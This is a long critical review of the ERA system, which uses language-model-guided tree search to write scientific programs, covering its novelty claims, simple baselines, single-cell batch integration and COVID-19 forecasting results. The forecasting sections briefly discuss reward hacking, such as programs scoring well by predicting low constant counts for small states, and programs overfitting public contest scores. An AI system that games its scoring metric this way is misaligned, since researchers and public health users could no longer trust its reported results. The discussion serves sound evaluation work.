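Some of the remaining claims of novelty are too strong. Aygün and colleagues still call ERA "novel in its LLM-driven rewriting approach", but ELM used a language model to rewrite programs in 2022, and FunSearch, AIDE and AlphaEvolve also did so before ERA. Tree search wasn't new either. Aygün and colleagues themselves described AIDE in their second reply as a prior tree-search method based on language models. Eight months before the ERA preprint, Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2025) also used Monte Carlo tree search to evolve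 heuristics in *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Comprehensive Exploration in LLM-Based Automatic Heuristic Design*. They kept every heuristic in the tree so that the search could return to ones that looked weak at first.

The authors also told Referee 1 that ERA "uniquely" brings in unstructured knowledge from the literature. However, Novikov and colleagues had already written that users can include relevant literature, including PDF files, in AlphaEvolve's prompt. A month after the ERA preprint, another group published *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025), which combines an AlphaEvolve-style search with automated literature research.

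### Real differences and untested ones

ERA's selection rule differs from those of FunSearch, AIDE and AlphaEvolve. ERA also uses research ideas more systematically than they do. The ERA team tested dozens of ideas in separate searches, while AlphaEvolve's prompts can include literature, but Novikov and colleagues don't build their study around that option.

The most important difference is the range of scientific problems ERA worked on. AlphaEvolve had beaten the best known results on about ten mathematical problems, but a computer can verify answers to those exactly. ERA worked on noisy data, and its results are competitive with those of methods that biologists and epidemiologists use. This supports the first of the authors' three claimed contributions. Their claim that recombination "in general" beats everything published is too strong, since only about half of the hybrids beat all published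 methods on the gene data and about a third beat the official forecast on COVID-19.

We don't know whether ERA's selection rule is better than the alternatives. ERA used far fewer programs than FunSearch, which led Referee 7 to suggest that tree search might be more sample-efficient, but FunSearch also used much weaker models and ran on different problems. AlphaEvolve, which doesn't use ERA's rule, also needed only thousands of samples where FunSearch needed millions. Better models probably explain much of the reduction in both cases.

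The closest published test is in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025). They ran greedy, Monte Carlo and evolutionary search on Kaggle competitions from MLE-bench and also varied the instructions for drafting, fixing and improving programs. They found that the effect of each choice depends on the other, so a search rule that helps with one set of instructions may not help with another. If the same is true of ERA, a comparison that changes both at once, like the one with AIDE, can't show which change matters.

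### Open systems after AlphaEvolve

AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, and other groups soon wrote open versions. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano, Tao and Wagner, 2025) lists OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and DeepEvolve among them. By 2026 there were many more, and they differ mostly in how they search. ShinkaEvolve rejects programs too similar to earlier ones and learns which language model to call. GEPA has the model write down lessons from earlier attempts, and EvoX changes its search strategy during a run.

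*CodeEvolve* (Assumpção and colleagues, 2025) presents another open system, which uses islands. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems. With equal budgets, it outperformed OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of nine. Results like these suggest that the open systems perform similarly to one another and to AlphaEvolve, at least on the mathematical problems most of them use as a benchmark.

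### Does elaborate code evolution beat simple baselines?

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, asked whether any of this machinery is necessary and tested two simple methods. One is best-of-N, which they call random sampling. The other, sequential sampling, generates a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran, and asks for another batch. It favours high-scoring programs only when it picks the winner at the end.

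Each simple method had the same budget as the more complicated system it was compared with: $20 per mathematical problem, 24 hours per Kaggle competition, and 50 programs per optimisation problem. The table shows how often each simple method matched or beat the more complicated system.

| Problems | Compared with | Best-of-N | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
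| Kaggle competitions | AIDE | 2 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Combinatorial optimisation | ShinkaEvolve | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

These samples are small, and Gideoni and colleagues had the budget for only one ShinkaEvolve run per mathematical problem. If two methods were equally good, one would often win six times out of ten by chance, so the Kaggle result suggests that sequential sampling and AIDE are about equal, not that sequential sampling, the simpler method, is better.

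The Kaggle row is the most relevant to ERA, whose tasks also involve fitting models to data. Best-of-N did worse than AIDE on eight of the ten competitions, which is consistent with the ERA team's finding that tree search beats best-of-1000 on Kaggle. But sequential sampling, which simply shows the model some earlier programs, closed the gap. ERA's advantage over best-of-N could therefore come mostly from putting an earlier program in the prompt, and much less from which program it chooses.

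Gideoni and colleagues also found that how people set up a problem can matter more than the search. One of the mathematical problems asks for the lowest possible bound, and AlphaEvolve and all the methods they tested improved it from 0.3523 to 0.3521. When the researchers rewrote the problem to allow a larger class of functions, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, a gain about 20 times as large as the one from search. Hints in the prompt also had a large effect. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result on a circle-packing problem in all three runs with its usual expert hints, but in only one with minimal hints.

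This setup takes a lot of human work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months finding the hidden constraints and the scores that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. ERA's users face the same problem when they choose a score. Much of ERA's success on the gene data may come from good summaries of published methods in the prompt.

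The simple methods may also do well with larger budgets. Gideoni and colleagues cite later work by Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), who spent hundreds of dollars per experiment on formal mathematical proofs and found that a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve.

### What changes during a search

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) studied 121 runs of OpenEvolve, GEPA, EvoX and ShinkaEvolve, each 100 rounds long, on tasks from mathematics and programming contests. They used a language model to label every change to the code and checked a sample of the labels by hand.

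Adjusting numerical settings was the most common change. Changes that restructured a program or made it run faster were rarer but more likely to raise the score. Adding an outside library looked even more useful, though this was the only label on which the language model and the human checkers agreed poorly. About 30% of the lines that a typical run added were exact copies of lines it had deleted earlier. The winning program was usually only four to six steps from the starting code, so most of the other programs did not contribute directly to it.

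Pelleriti and colleagues also tested how much of the late progress was just tuning. They took programs from the middle of the mathematical runs and adjusted only the numbers in them with a standard optimisation method, allowing 24 tests per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best score of the whole run.

ERA still beat the published gene-data methods after they were tuned, but that doesn't show that ERA's late improvements needed a language model. In the satellite-image search, ordinary tuning of an earlier program might have found some of the small late gains with far fewer runs, though the neural networks in that task take longer to test than most mathematical programs.

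The researchers also found overfitting on the contest problems when they rescored programs on private tests. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private rating fell by 1,610 points, and OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the same problem. A fair comparison of ERA with other systems would therefore use held-out data rather than the best score during a search.

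Neither Gideoni and colleagues nor Pelleriti and colleagues tested ERA, so their results don't show that a simpler method would have matched it on the scientific tasks. Searching for programs on the gene data would be a good way to find out, because each search would take only about three days on one graphics processor. Researchers could give sequential sampling, AIDE and an open version of AlphaEvolve the same language model, the same summaries of published methods and the same number of programs as ERA, then compare each method's best program on the held-out datasets.

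## Merging single-cell gene data from different laboratories

Almost every cell in a body has the same genes, but a neuron and a white blood cell use different ones. When a cell uses a gene, it makes RNA copies of it. Single-cell RNA sequencing counts these copies, gene by gene, in each of thousands of cells. The counts form a large table with a row for each cell and a column for each gene, and most of the entries are zero. Biologists use these tables to sort cells into types and to find out, for example, how a diseased kidney differs from a healthy one.

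Laboratories handle tissue differently, use different machines and capture different shares of the RNA. These differences shift the measurements, so two T cells from different laboratories can look less alike than two unrelated cells from the same one. The shifts are called batch effects, and batch integration removes them so that biologists can analyse all the cells together. Aygün and colleagues report nearly 300 existing tools for this.

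### How a correction can erase biology

Suppose two laboratories each sequence a batch of the same number of blood cells, and one gene has a count of 10 in every T cell and 0 in every other cell. The first batch has 20% T cells and the second has 60%, so the gene averages 2 in the first and 6 in the second. A simple correction would shift both averages to 4 by adding 2 to every cell's count in the first batch and subtracting 2 from every cell's count in the second. The T cells would then have counts of 12 in the first batch and 8 in the second, although their counts were the same before the correction.

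A correction can also remove a real difference completely. If one laboratory sequenced only patients and the other only healthy people, and the disease raises a gene's activity in every cell, matching the averages removes the effect of the disease. The table alone doesn't show which differences are technical.

### How OpenProblems scores a method

OpenProblems is a public platform with 13 benchmarks for single-cell analysis, according to Open Problems' *Benchmarks*. The ERA team used version 2.0.0 of its batch integration benchmark. A method can return its result as a corrected gene table, an embedding (a short list of numbers for each cell) or a graph that links each cell to similar ones, as Mueller, Luecken and Strobl explain in *Batch Integration*.

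The benchmark has 13 metrics. Some measure how well a method mixes the batches, and others measure how well it preserves biological differences, such as whether cells of the same type stay together. A method has to do both, since shuffling the cells at random would mix the batches very well but also mix up the cell types. Applying the 13 metrics to six datasets from humans and mice gives 78 measurements.

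Each metric has its own range, so OpenProblems rescales it using seven control methods. These include doing nothing, shuffling the cells, and placing each cell according to its known type. The formula is

scaled score = (raw score − worst control) / (best control − worst control)

On one measure of mixing, the worst control scores about 0.53 and the best about 0.98, so a raw score of 0.76 becomes a scaled score of about 0.5. The ERA team limited scaled scores to the range from 0 to 1, counted every missing measurement as zero and averaged all 78.

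Counting missing measurements as zero makes sense when a program crashes, but a measurement can also be missing because the method doesn't return the kind of output the metric needs. The published version of BBKNN returns only a graph, which works with six of the 13 metrics. Its overall score therefore can't exceed 0.46, however good the graph is.

The same rule helps ComBat, the best published method in the team's ranking. On the current leaderboard, a neural-network method called scVI has a higher average than ComBat on nine of the 13 metrics. But scVI has no result for the metric that compares the most variable genes before and after correction, because that metric needs a corrected gene table. The missing result can lower its overall score by up to 0.077 points. For a biologist who doesn't need the corrected table, scVI may be the stronger method, which would make beating ComBat slightly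 easier than it sounds.

This rule also hurt some of the large pre-trained models that the team left out for poor performance. Two of the six have no results on the current page, so they rank low because their runs failed, not because their corrections were poor.

### The search data and the test

The team kept the six benchmark datasets out of the search. To find a substitute, they filtered CELLxGENE, a public collection of single-cell data, for datasets of healthy human cells with at least ten cell types, seven donors and two of the sequencing technologies in the benchmark. They picked one of the 22 datasets that qualified and drew 20,000 cells from it for the search and 20,000 for validation. They treated each donor as a batch.

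The search used only healthy human cells, but the final test, on 1.7 million cells, included mouse tissue and a dataset on diabetic kidney disease. A program that suited only the search data would probably have done badly on this test.

ERA's version beat the published one for eight of the nine methods. BBKNN (TS), where TS stands for tree search, was the best of the 40 programs that beat every published method. Its overall score was 14% higher than ComBat's.

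### Inside the best program

Aygün and colleagues print the code of BBKNN (TS) in full. It has five steps:

1. Scale each cell's counts to a total of 10,000, take logarithms, and put all genes on a common scale.
2. Use ComBat to correct each gene in each batch.
3. Reduce the genes to 100 principal components, the combinations of genes that vary most between cells.
4. For each cell, find the ten most similar cells in every batch.
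5. Merge these lists, keep the 50 most similar cells and link them in a graph.

ComBat dates from 2007 and was designed for microarrays, an older way of measuring gene activity. For each gene, it estimates how far a batch's average and spread differ from the rest and adjusts the batch to match. Estimates from small batches are unreliable, so ComBat stabilizes them by pooling information across genes.

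ComBat adjusts a gene in the same way for every cell in a batch, so it can't fully correct a batch effect that is stronger in T cells than in other cells. The neighbour search can partly compensate, because it links each T cell to the closest cells in the other batches even if a gap remains.

Step 5 differs from the published method, which combines the full lists. With five batches or fewer, ERA's program keeps every neighbour it finds. With 20 batches, it finds about 200 and drops three quarters of them, so a batch that is still far from a cell after ComBat can lose all its links to that cell. This makes the graph less balanced between batches, but it could help when a batch lacks a cell type, because the full lists would link cells of that type to cells of the wrong type in that batch.

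The program first used ComBat at attempt 429, when the language model added it to correct the principal components before the existing neighbour search. According to a comment in the code, the search "remains largely the same".

### What caused the gain

To find out which steps mattered, Aygün and colleagues removed some of them by hand and scored each shortened program on the benchmark three times. They also replaced ERA's neighbour search with the standard BBKNN package. Correcting the data with ComBat before computing the principal components was critical with either neighbour search. The gain therefore came mainly from combining ComBat with BBKNN, and much less from how ERA implemented BBKNN. A scientist who already uses the BBKNN package could probably get much of the benefit by adding ComBat, which takes one line of code.

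The combination also suits the way programs are scored. BBKNN (TS) returns both an embedding and a graph, and comments in the code list some of the metrics that will use the embedding. The neighbour search changes only the graph, so the program should score much like ComBat on metrics that use the embedding, and its advantage should come mostly from the graph. Returning both outputs is fair because biologists use both.

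The comparison with the published BBKNN is lopsided because the published method returns only a graph, which gave it a score of zero on seven of the 13 metrics. Aygün and colleagues report that ERA's version equalled or beat it on 11 metrics, including those seven. On the six metrics that can be used to compare both versions, ERA's did at least as well on four and worse on two.

The team also made a fairer comparison for each method, using only the measurements that the published program and all three of ERA's versions had completed. But the eight wins out of nine come from the overall score, which counts missing measurements as zero.

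ERA's versions still did better on the held-out data when the published methods used tuned settings, which suggests that poor settings don't fully explain the gains either. Experts listed each published method's settings with a range of values to try, and Optuna, a standard tuning tool, searched for the best ones on the training cells.

The tuning was fairly light, though. Optuna ran five trials per setting, so a method with six settings got 30 trials, while ERA wrote 500 programs in each of three searches. One of the tuned methods, mnnCorrect, ran out of memory on all six datasets, so it couldn't be compared. No choice of settings would make the published BBKNN return an embedding. The control makes poor settings an unlikely explanation for most of the gains, but it doesn't show how the published methods would do if they received as much effort as ERA's.

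### Programs that failed on large datasets

ERA's three versions of a method usually scored about the same. The exceptions were mostly programs that failed on the larger test datasets. One BBKNN version completed only 30 of the 78 measurements, which limited its overall score to at most about 0.38. The worst version of Scanorama completed 57, and the worst version of TabVI completed 45.

The first step of BBKNN (TS), which puts all genes on a common scale, can easily run out of memory. Most entries in a gene table are zero, and computers can store the table compactly by leaving the zeros out. Scaling turns nearly every zero into another number, so the full table has to be stored. At eight bytes per number, a table of 20,000 cells and 2,000 genes takes only about 0.3 gigabytes. For 300,000 cells, roughly the average size of the test datasets, it takes 4.8 gigabytes, and each working copy takes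 as much again.

If the BBKNN version with 30 measurements had done best on the small validation set, the team would have chosen it and found the problem only in the final test. Finding the winner also took some luck, because only one of the three BBKNN searches produced it. A scientist who ran a single search would probably have ended up with a weaker program.

### Objections to the benchmark

Referee 9 gave the most detailed criticism of this experiment in Nature's published review file. The referee had wanted a completely new method instead of a combination of known ones, and agreed that ERA had improved the score but called most of the gains over the previous best "minimal" and the largest "modest".

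This seems fair for most of the 40 winning programs. Scores vary by around 5% between runs, so a 14% lead is probably real, but a program that beats ComBat by 1% or 2% may not be better.

Referee 9 also called batch integration a preprocessing task that doesn't drive new biological insights, and suspected that the team chose it because a benchmark already existed. Good preprocessing is still useful because every later analysis depends on it, though a higher score on this task is not a discovery about cells.

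The objection to the cell-type labels is more serious. Biologists often label cells by grouping them with an existing computer method and then naming the groups. Most of the 13 metrics use these labels, so a program can score well by reproducing that method's groups, including its mistakes. The code of BBKNN (TS) doesn't use the labels, but ERA selected programs by a score that depends on them.

Referee 9's last objection was that integrating CELLxGENE data across patients probably removes true biological signal. Several metrics measure whether batches mix within each cell type. If one patient's T cells really differ from another's, a program can raise its score by removing the difference, which may be exactly what someone studying why a disease affects patients differently needs to see. The referee contrasted this with sequencing the same sample side by side on different platforms, where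 any systematic difference must be technical. The code of BBKNN (TS) is public, so other researchers could test it on such data without running a new search.

Referee 9 acknowledged that these are problems with the benchmark in general, so they also affect the published methods. ERA still leads on the benchmark, but the problems make it harder to know how much that lead would matter in a real study.

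Nature's file contains no reply to Referee 9. The report had probably not arrived when Brenner sent the first replies in February 2026, since he mentioned that the editor had not yet heard from the domain reviewers. The closest thing to an answer is the authors' reply to another referee, who had raised reward hacking. They pointed out that the test data were far larger than the search data and quite different from them. That is a good answer to the worry that ERA's programs suit only one dataset, but it doesn't address Referee 9's objections, because the search and the test used the same metrics and the same kind of labels.

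*Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting*, published outside the review process the day after Google's announcement, was more favourable. Its author, at the University of Virginia, thought the gains in batch integration looked "real and meaningful" and the benchmark seemed reasonably well designed. The author also liked that the best programs are mostly hybrids of known algorithms, which makes them fairly easy to understand. But the author warned that a high rank on a leaderboard doesn't always carry over to other datasets or to applied work, and called independent replication critical.

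### The leaderboard in 2026

The claim that ERA's programs beat the leaderboard is based on scores the team computed itself, using OpenProblems' data and metrics. In August 2026, no method on the leaderboard was listed under ERA's name. The main page listed 18 methods, and its automatic checks flagged 15 serious problems, nearly all of them missing results. One method, BBKNN, was missing 55% of its measurements.

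Mueller, Luecken and colleagues have also published a release candidate of *Batch Integration*, version 2.1.0, with 24 methods and 17 metrics. One addition, Density-Adaptive BBSG, has the highest average of any method on two of the metrics. But the release candidate contains only 1,862 of the 3,162 results it should have, so any ranking that counts missing results as zero would depend heavily on which programs finished. It also has no entry under ERA's name, so the 14% lead of BBKNN (TS) applies only to version 2.0.0 and the methods listed there in July 2025.

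## Forecasting COVID-19 hospital admissions, in retrospect and live

Forecasting is a good test for ERA because hospitals report within a few weeks how many patients they admitted, and the forecasts can be checked against those counts. The gene-data score, by contrast, depends on cell labels that may contain mistakes. The ERA team first tested its COVID-19 programs on past weeks. From November 2025 it also submitted live forecasts for COVID-19, flu and RSV (respiratory syncytial virus).

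### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Nicholas Reich's laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran the hub from its opening in April 2020 until summer 2024. In that time it collected over 9,000 submissions from 130 models, according to NFIDD's *Evaluating real-world outbreak forecasts*, a lesson from a course on forecasting infectious diseases. The CDC restarted the hub under its own management in November 2024.

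Every week, each team predicts the number of new COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 jurisdictions (the states, Washington DC and Puerto Rico) for the current week and each of the next three. Each prediction consists of 23 quantiles. A team's 5% quantile, for instance, is the number that it thinks the true count has a 5% chance of falling below. A full submission contains 52 × 4 × 23 = 4,784 numbers, and teams can add a forecast for the whole country.

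The hub asks for quantiles because a single number would hide how uncertain these forecasts are. In the CDC's similar project for flu, the combined forecast of 11 November 2026 put national admissions for the week ending 28 November between 8,300 and 34,400 (CDC, *Forecasts of Flu Hospital Admissions*, 2026). Hospital planners who saw only the middle of that range might not prepare for a much worse week.

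The hub combines the submissions into an ensemble by taking the median of all the models' values for each quantile. If three models predict 80, 100 and 170 admissions, the ensemble predicts 100, and it would still predict 100 if the highest prediction were 1,700. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, and nobody has to know in advance which model will do best.

This simple method is hard to beat. Delphi, a forecasting group at Carnegie Mellon University, reports that the ensemble had the best average score of any COVID-19 forecast in the 2024–25 season. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* also places the flu ensemble among the top performers. But a single model, PSI-PROF, did better than the ensemble in the 2024–25 flu season, with an average error score of 128.6 against 140.8.

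The COVID-19 ensemble also had few models to draw on. The NFIDD data for 2024–25 contain only 17 outside models from 12 teams, although Aygün and colleagues describe a hub with dozens of teams. Several of those models have forecasts for only part of the season. The flu ensemble, by comparison, had 46 forecasts from 36 groups in one week of November 2026. The COVID-19 ensemble was probably easier to beat because it had so few models.

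### The Weighted Interval Score

The hub scores forecasts with the Weighted Interval Score (WIS), where lower is better. It pairs the quantiles into intervals. The 5% and 95% quantiles, for example, form an interval that should contain the true count 90% of the time. The 23 quantiles give a median and 11 such intervals. The formula is

WIS = (½ · |y − m| + Σ [(α/2) · (u − l) + miss]) / (K + ½)

Here y is the true count, m is the median forecast, and the sum is over K intervals, each from l to u. Under the forecast, the true count has probability α of falling outside the interval, so α is 0.1 for a 90% interval. The miss is the distance from the true count to the nearest end of the interval, or zero if the count is inside.

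Suppose a forecast has only two intervals. Its median is 100, its 50% interval runs from 85 to 120, and its 90% interval runs from 60 to 160. The true count is 130.

- The median is off by 30, and half of that is 15.
- The 50% interval is 35 wide, which costs 0.25 × 35 = 8.75. The true count is 10 above its upper end, so the total is 18.75.
- The 90% interval is 100 wide, which costs 0.05 × 100 = 5. It contains the true count, so there is no miss.

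These add up to 38.75, and dividing by 2.5 gives a WIS of 15.5.

A more confident forecast with the same median might have a 50% interval from 95 to 105 and a 90% interval from 88 to 112.

| Forecast | WIS if the true count is 102 | WIS if the true count is 130 |
|---|---|---|
| Wide intervals | 5.9 | 15.5 |
| Narrow intervals | 1.9 | 24.7 |

Narrow intervals improve a team's score when the forecast is nearly right but worsen it a lot when it isn't, so a team scores best, on average, by reporting its actual uncertainty.

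WIS is measured in admissions. If a team set all 23 quantiles to the same number, its WIS would equal the absolute error of that number. This makes the score easy to read, but large states dominate the average. A forecast of 1,100 for a true count of 1,000 adds 100 times as much error as a forecast of 11 for a true count of 10, although both are 10% too high. A search that minimises average WIS will therefore mostly reduce error in large states such as California and Texas, and in the busiest weeks of the winter.

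### One season, with a new model every few weeks

In the first of their two retrospective experiments, Aygün and colleagues had ERA search for a new forecasting program every few weeks through the 2024–25 season. For each search, they set aside the latest six weeks of data for scoring and trained the programs on earlier data, going back to August 2020. The highest-scoring of 2,000 programs then forecast the weeks that followed. The programs used only past admissions and the population of each jurisdiction.

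Over the season, the resulting forecasts had an average error (WIS) of 26, about 10% lower than the ensemble's 29. They also did better than the ensemble in most jurisdictions.

Other evaluations give the same ensemble very different averages for that season. Delphi reports 35.2, and the NFIDD table has 41.2. The NFIDD average covers forecasts into July and includes the national total, where errors are far larger. The forecasting site Metaculus submitted forecasts for only one location, evidently the whole country, and averaged 1,315. WIS values are comparable only when they cover the same places, weeks and version of the data, so ERA's 26 should be compared only with the ensemble's 29.

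Choosing a new program every few weeks lets the method adapt when the epidemic changes, but six weeks of data is limited evidence for choosing among 2,000 programs. If admissions rise throughout those weeks, ERA will favour programs that forecast rises well, possibly just before admissions start to fall.

### The advantage of hindsight

The ensemble made its forecasts live, while ERA's programs made theirs afterwards with better data. Hospitals often report late, so the first figure for a week tends to be incomplete, and the CDC revises it as more reports come in. Shemetov and Weber (2025), in *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, list incomplete first reports among the main difficulties of forecasting. First reports were still incomplete in the flu data of 11 November 2026, where 32 of the 52 jurisdictions had reports from fewer than 80% of their hospitals for the latest week.

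Suppose a state's weekly admissions rise by 10% a week, from 100 to 110 to 121, but the first report includes only 85% of the latest week's admissions. A live forecaster sees 100, 110 and 103, and could easily conclude that the wave has peaked. Someone making the same forecast months later sees the complete count of 121 and predicts about 133 for the next week.

Aygün and colleagues used the data as they stood on 1 May 2025 for the whole season, and they acknowledge that this ignores any differences from the data forecasters had at the time. ERA's programs therefore used corrected figures for December, while the teams behind the ensemble had used the first reports. In one week of January 2025, those teams had no new data because that week's release didn't happen.

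To measure the effect of hindsight, Delphi reran one of its own flu models with the latest version of the data and changed nothing else. The scores improved by about 20%, twice ERA's lead over the ensemble. COVID-19 figures may need smaller corrections than flu figures, and ERA's programs may depend less on the latest week's data than Delphi's model does. But hindsight could explain the whole lead, so the season average of 26 is weak evidence that ERA would have beaten the ensemble at the time.

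The team could have avoided this, because the hub's data carry the date of each version, so a retrospective study can give each forecast only the figures that existed on the day it was meant to be made. *Single-cell analysis and infectious disease forecasting*, by a University of Virginia forecaster, pointed out in September 2025 that models with strong historical results have failed in real time for this kind of reason. Its author wanted to see a live test before calling ERA's forecasts a breakthrough.

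### Three weeks in April

The paper's better-known claim, that 14 of ERA's models beat the CDC ensemble, comes from a second experiment. This experiment compared the 50 strategies built from published models, recombination and AI tools, along with ERA's rolling model from the first experiment. It covered three reference dates, 5, 12 and 19 April 2025, each the Saturday that ends the current week of a forecast.

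| Forecast | Average WIS, whole season | Average WIS, three weeks in April |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 29 | 12.85 |
| ERA's rolling model | 26 | 14.39 |
| Best of the 50 strategies | | 11.63 |

Three weeks of results are weak evidence of how a model will perform over a full season. The rolling model beat the ensemble by 10% over the season but lost to it by 12% in April. A strategy that won by 9.5% in April could therefore easily lose over a full winter.

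The test's 624 forecasts, from three reference dates, four horizons and 52 jurisdictions, are also not independent. They cover only six different weeks, each counted up to three times, and hospital admissions in neighbouring states tend to rise and fall together. A program that happened to predict the right rate of decline would therefore do well on hundreds of forecasts at once.

April was also quiet. The ensemble's error was less than half its season average, and the winter wave was over in most states. A forecast of no change in admissions can do quite well in such weeks, so the hub includes one as a baseline. Nine of ERA's programs did worse than that baseline. The validation weeks ran from 22 February to 29 March, when admissions were already falling in many places, so the searches could have favoured programs that suited the end of a wave. We don't know how well the 14 winning programs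 would have performed in November or at the peak.

Luck probably helped the best strategy too, just as it inflates the best score in a long search. If all 50 strategies were exactly as good as the ensemble and their three-week averages varied by chance with a standard deviation of about 5%, the best would appear to beat the ensemble by about 11%. The actual lead was 9.5%. The chance variation may have been smaller than 5%, since the strategies all faced the same weeks. But a public health agency would have had to pick one strategy before April, and the count of 14 doesn't show whether the agency could have picked one that beat the ensemble.

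Hindsight is less of a problem here than in the first experiment. The corrected data improved Delphi's flu model mostly while flu was rising or near its peak, and hardly at all during the decline.

The team used data from 1 May, but the forecasts with a reference date of 19 April extend to the week ending 10 May. Over the three reference dates, 156 of the 624 forecasts are for weeks that ended after 1 May. Another 156 are for the week ending 26 April, for which hospitals could have filed little more than a first report by 1 May. Aygün and colleagues don't explain in their methods how they scored these forecasts. Since they count all 624, they probably used later data for the scoring, which would be reasonable.

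The team replaced missing values in the data with zeros so that ERA's programs would run. A less likely but serious possibility is that the weeks after 1 May also counted as zeros, in which case the test would have rewarded forecasts that were too low. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened, and the team could settle the question by publishing the true counts it used.

### What the best hybrids combined

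Among the winning hybrids, Aygün and colleagues highlight two pairs of parent models.

The first pair is CEPH-Rtrend, from Indiana University, and UMass-ar6_pooled. CEPH-Rtrend estimates the reproductive number, which is how many people each infected person infects, and uses it to project the epidemic. If each round of infection takes a week and the number is 1.2, then 100 admissions become 120, 144 and 173. This method follows a growing epidemic well but overshoots when admissions start to fall. UMass-ar6_pooled, the autoregressive model, is fitted to many past waves across all the jurisdictions, so it can limit a projection that would otherwise keep growing.

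The second pair is UMass-gbqr, which uses boosted decision trees, and CMU-climate_baseline, which bases its forecast on the spread of admissions in the seven weeks around the same date in earlier years. In the hybrid, CMU-climate_baseline provides the usual seasonal pattern, and the decision trees can model how the current season differs from it.

Surprisingly, many of the winning hybrids had the climate model as a parent, even though it did very badly alone. Its average WIS in the NFIDD table is 130, more than twice that of the hub's flat baseline. Nearly all of its misses came from predicting too many admissions, probably because it averages over earlier and worse winters. But it can still be right about the time of year when admissions fall, so a hybrid can take the seasonal pattern from it and the level from recent weeks.

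Delphi's forecasters had combined the same components by hand. One of their models relied almost entirely on the recent trend to forecast the nearest week. It gave more weight to the seasonal pattern for later weeks and for the extreme quantiles, which are hard to estimate from a few weeks of recent data. The model forecast flu admissions well while they were rising, but did worse at the peak and afterwards, probably because the 2024–25 season was higher and longer than earlier ones. ERA's hybrids could have the same weakness, and a test in April wouldn't show it.

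These explanations are plausible, but Aygün and colleagues arrived at them by looking at the winning programs. They don't report removing one parent's contribution from a hybrid to see how much worse it became, as they did for the best gene-data program.

### Live forecasts for flu, COVID-19 and RSV

Live forecasting avoids the hindsight problem because forecasters can't use corrections made to the data later. When the CDC's flu challenge opened in November 2025, Google began submitting weekly forecasts for every state and horizon, according to Google Research (2026). It joined the COVID-19 hub and a new CDC hub for RSV late that year.

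Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) describe the results in *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*. Five of the six authors also worked on the ERA paper, and the sixth is Reich. The team had the system write several models for each virus, using a variety of methods, and combined them into an ensemble that consistently matched or outperformed the CDC's ensemble. They report that the system also handled RSV, despite having little past data to learn from, a problem they call a "cold start".

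The comparison is therefore between two ensembles. It doesn't show that any single program written by ERA can beat the CDC's ensemble, and some of Google's success must come from averaging, which improves almost any group's forecasts. The CDC also lists Google among the contributors to its flu forecasts, so Google's forecast was probably an input to the ensemble it was compared with. Including it would have made little difference, because that ensemble takes the median of dozens of models.

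The team changed the method in two ways to address problems in the retrospective study. First, Martinson and colleagues had ERA minimise errors on a logarithmic scale, and found in controlled tests on past data that this prevents reward hacking. The reason may be that on the ordinary scale, predicting 5 admissions when the true count is 10 adds almost nothing to the total error compared with the errors in large states. A program can therefore predict low constant numbers for small states and quiet weeks and still score well. A referee of the original paper had worried about this kind of forecast. On a logarithmic scale, predicting 5 instead of 10 is penalised as much as predicting 500 instead of 1,000.

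The second change is an automated judge that checks during the search whether a program still follows the scientific theory it is supposed to use. In the earlier study, people made this check after the search had ended, when it was too late to steer ERA back to the theory.

Dorfman and Brenner report that Google had the best season-average accuracy for all three viruses. They rank the models by relative WIS, with the CDC ensemble set to 1, so a model at 0.9 would have 10% less error than the ensemble. They don't state the size of Google's lead in the text, but Google is unlikely to have come first three times by luck. If five equally good teams had competed for each virus, any given team would have had a 1 in 125 chance of winning all three. The three results aren't fully independent, since one team used similar methods for all of them in the same winter, but they are still much stronger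 evidence than three weeks in April.

That winter's flu season was also demanding. CDC's *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2026) shows that the weekly hospitalization rate had its second-highest peak since 2010–11. Forecasts usually fail at peaks. CDC's *FluSight 2023-2024 Evaluation* shows that forecasters' intervals were least reliable at the peak of the 2023–24 flu season, and Delphi found that errors roughly doubled at the peak a year later.

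### How independent the live results are

Google's May 2026 announcement mentions public CDC leaderboards for all three viruses. According to the more precise April announcement, Reich runs the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19, but there was none for RSV, so the claim about RSV rests on Google's internal analysis. Reich was also a consultant on the project (Google Research doesn't specify whether paid) and an author of the manuscript.

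This matters less than it would for most benchmarks. Teams submit their forecasts before the outcome, the hubs store them in public, and hospitals supply the true counts, so anyone can recalculate the ranking. The CDC's records also confirm that Google took part. Its model, Google_SAI-FluEns, appears in CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) and was still in the forecasts that CDC (2026) published at the end of May. Those documents list or plot the forecasts but don't rank them. The CDC does score every team against the final data after flu seasons, and such an evaluation for 2025–26 is the best outside check on Google's result.

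Models that miss weeks have to be ranked carefully, because raw average scores can mislead. By July 2025, before the live test that Google describes, the COVID-19 hub had 12 weekly submissions from a model called Google_SAI-Ensemble. Their average WIS was 25.7, far below the hub ensemble's 41.2. But the hub ensemble's average covers 33 weeks, including the winter peak, and Google's 12 weeks may have been easier to forecast.

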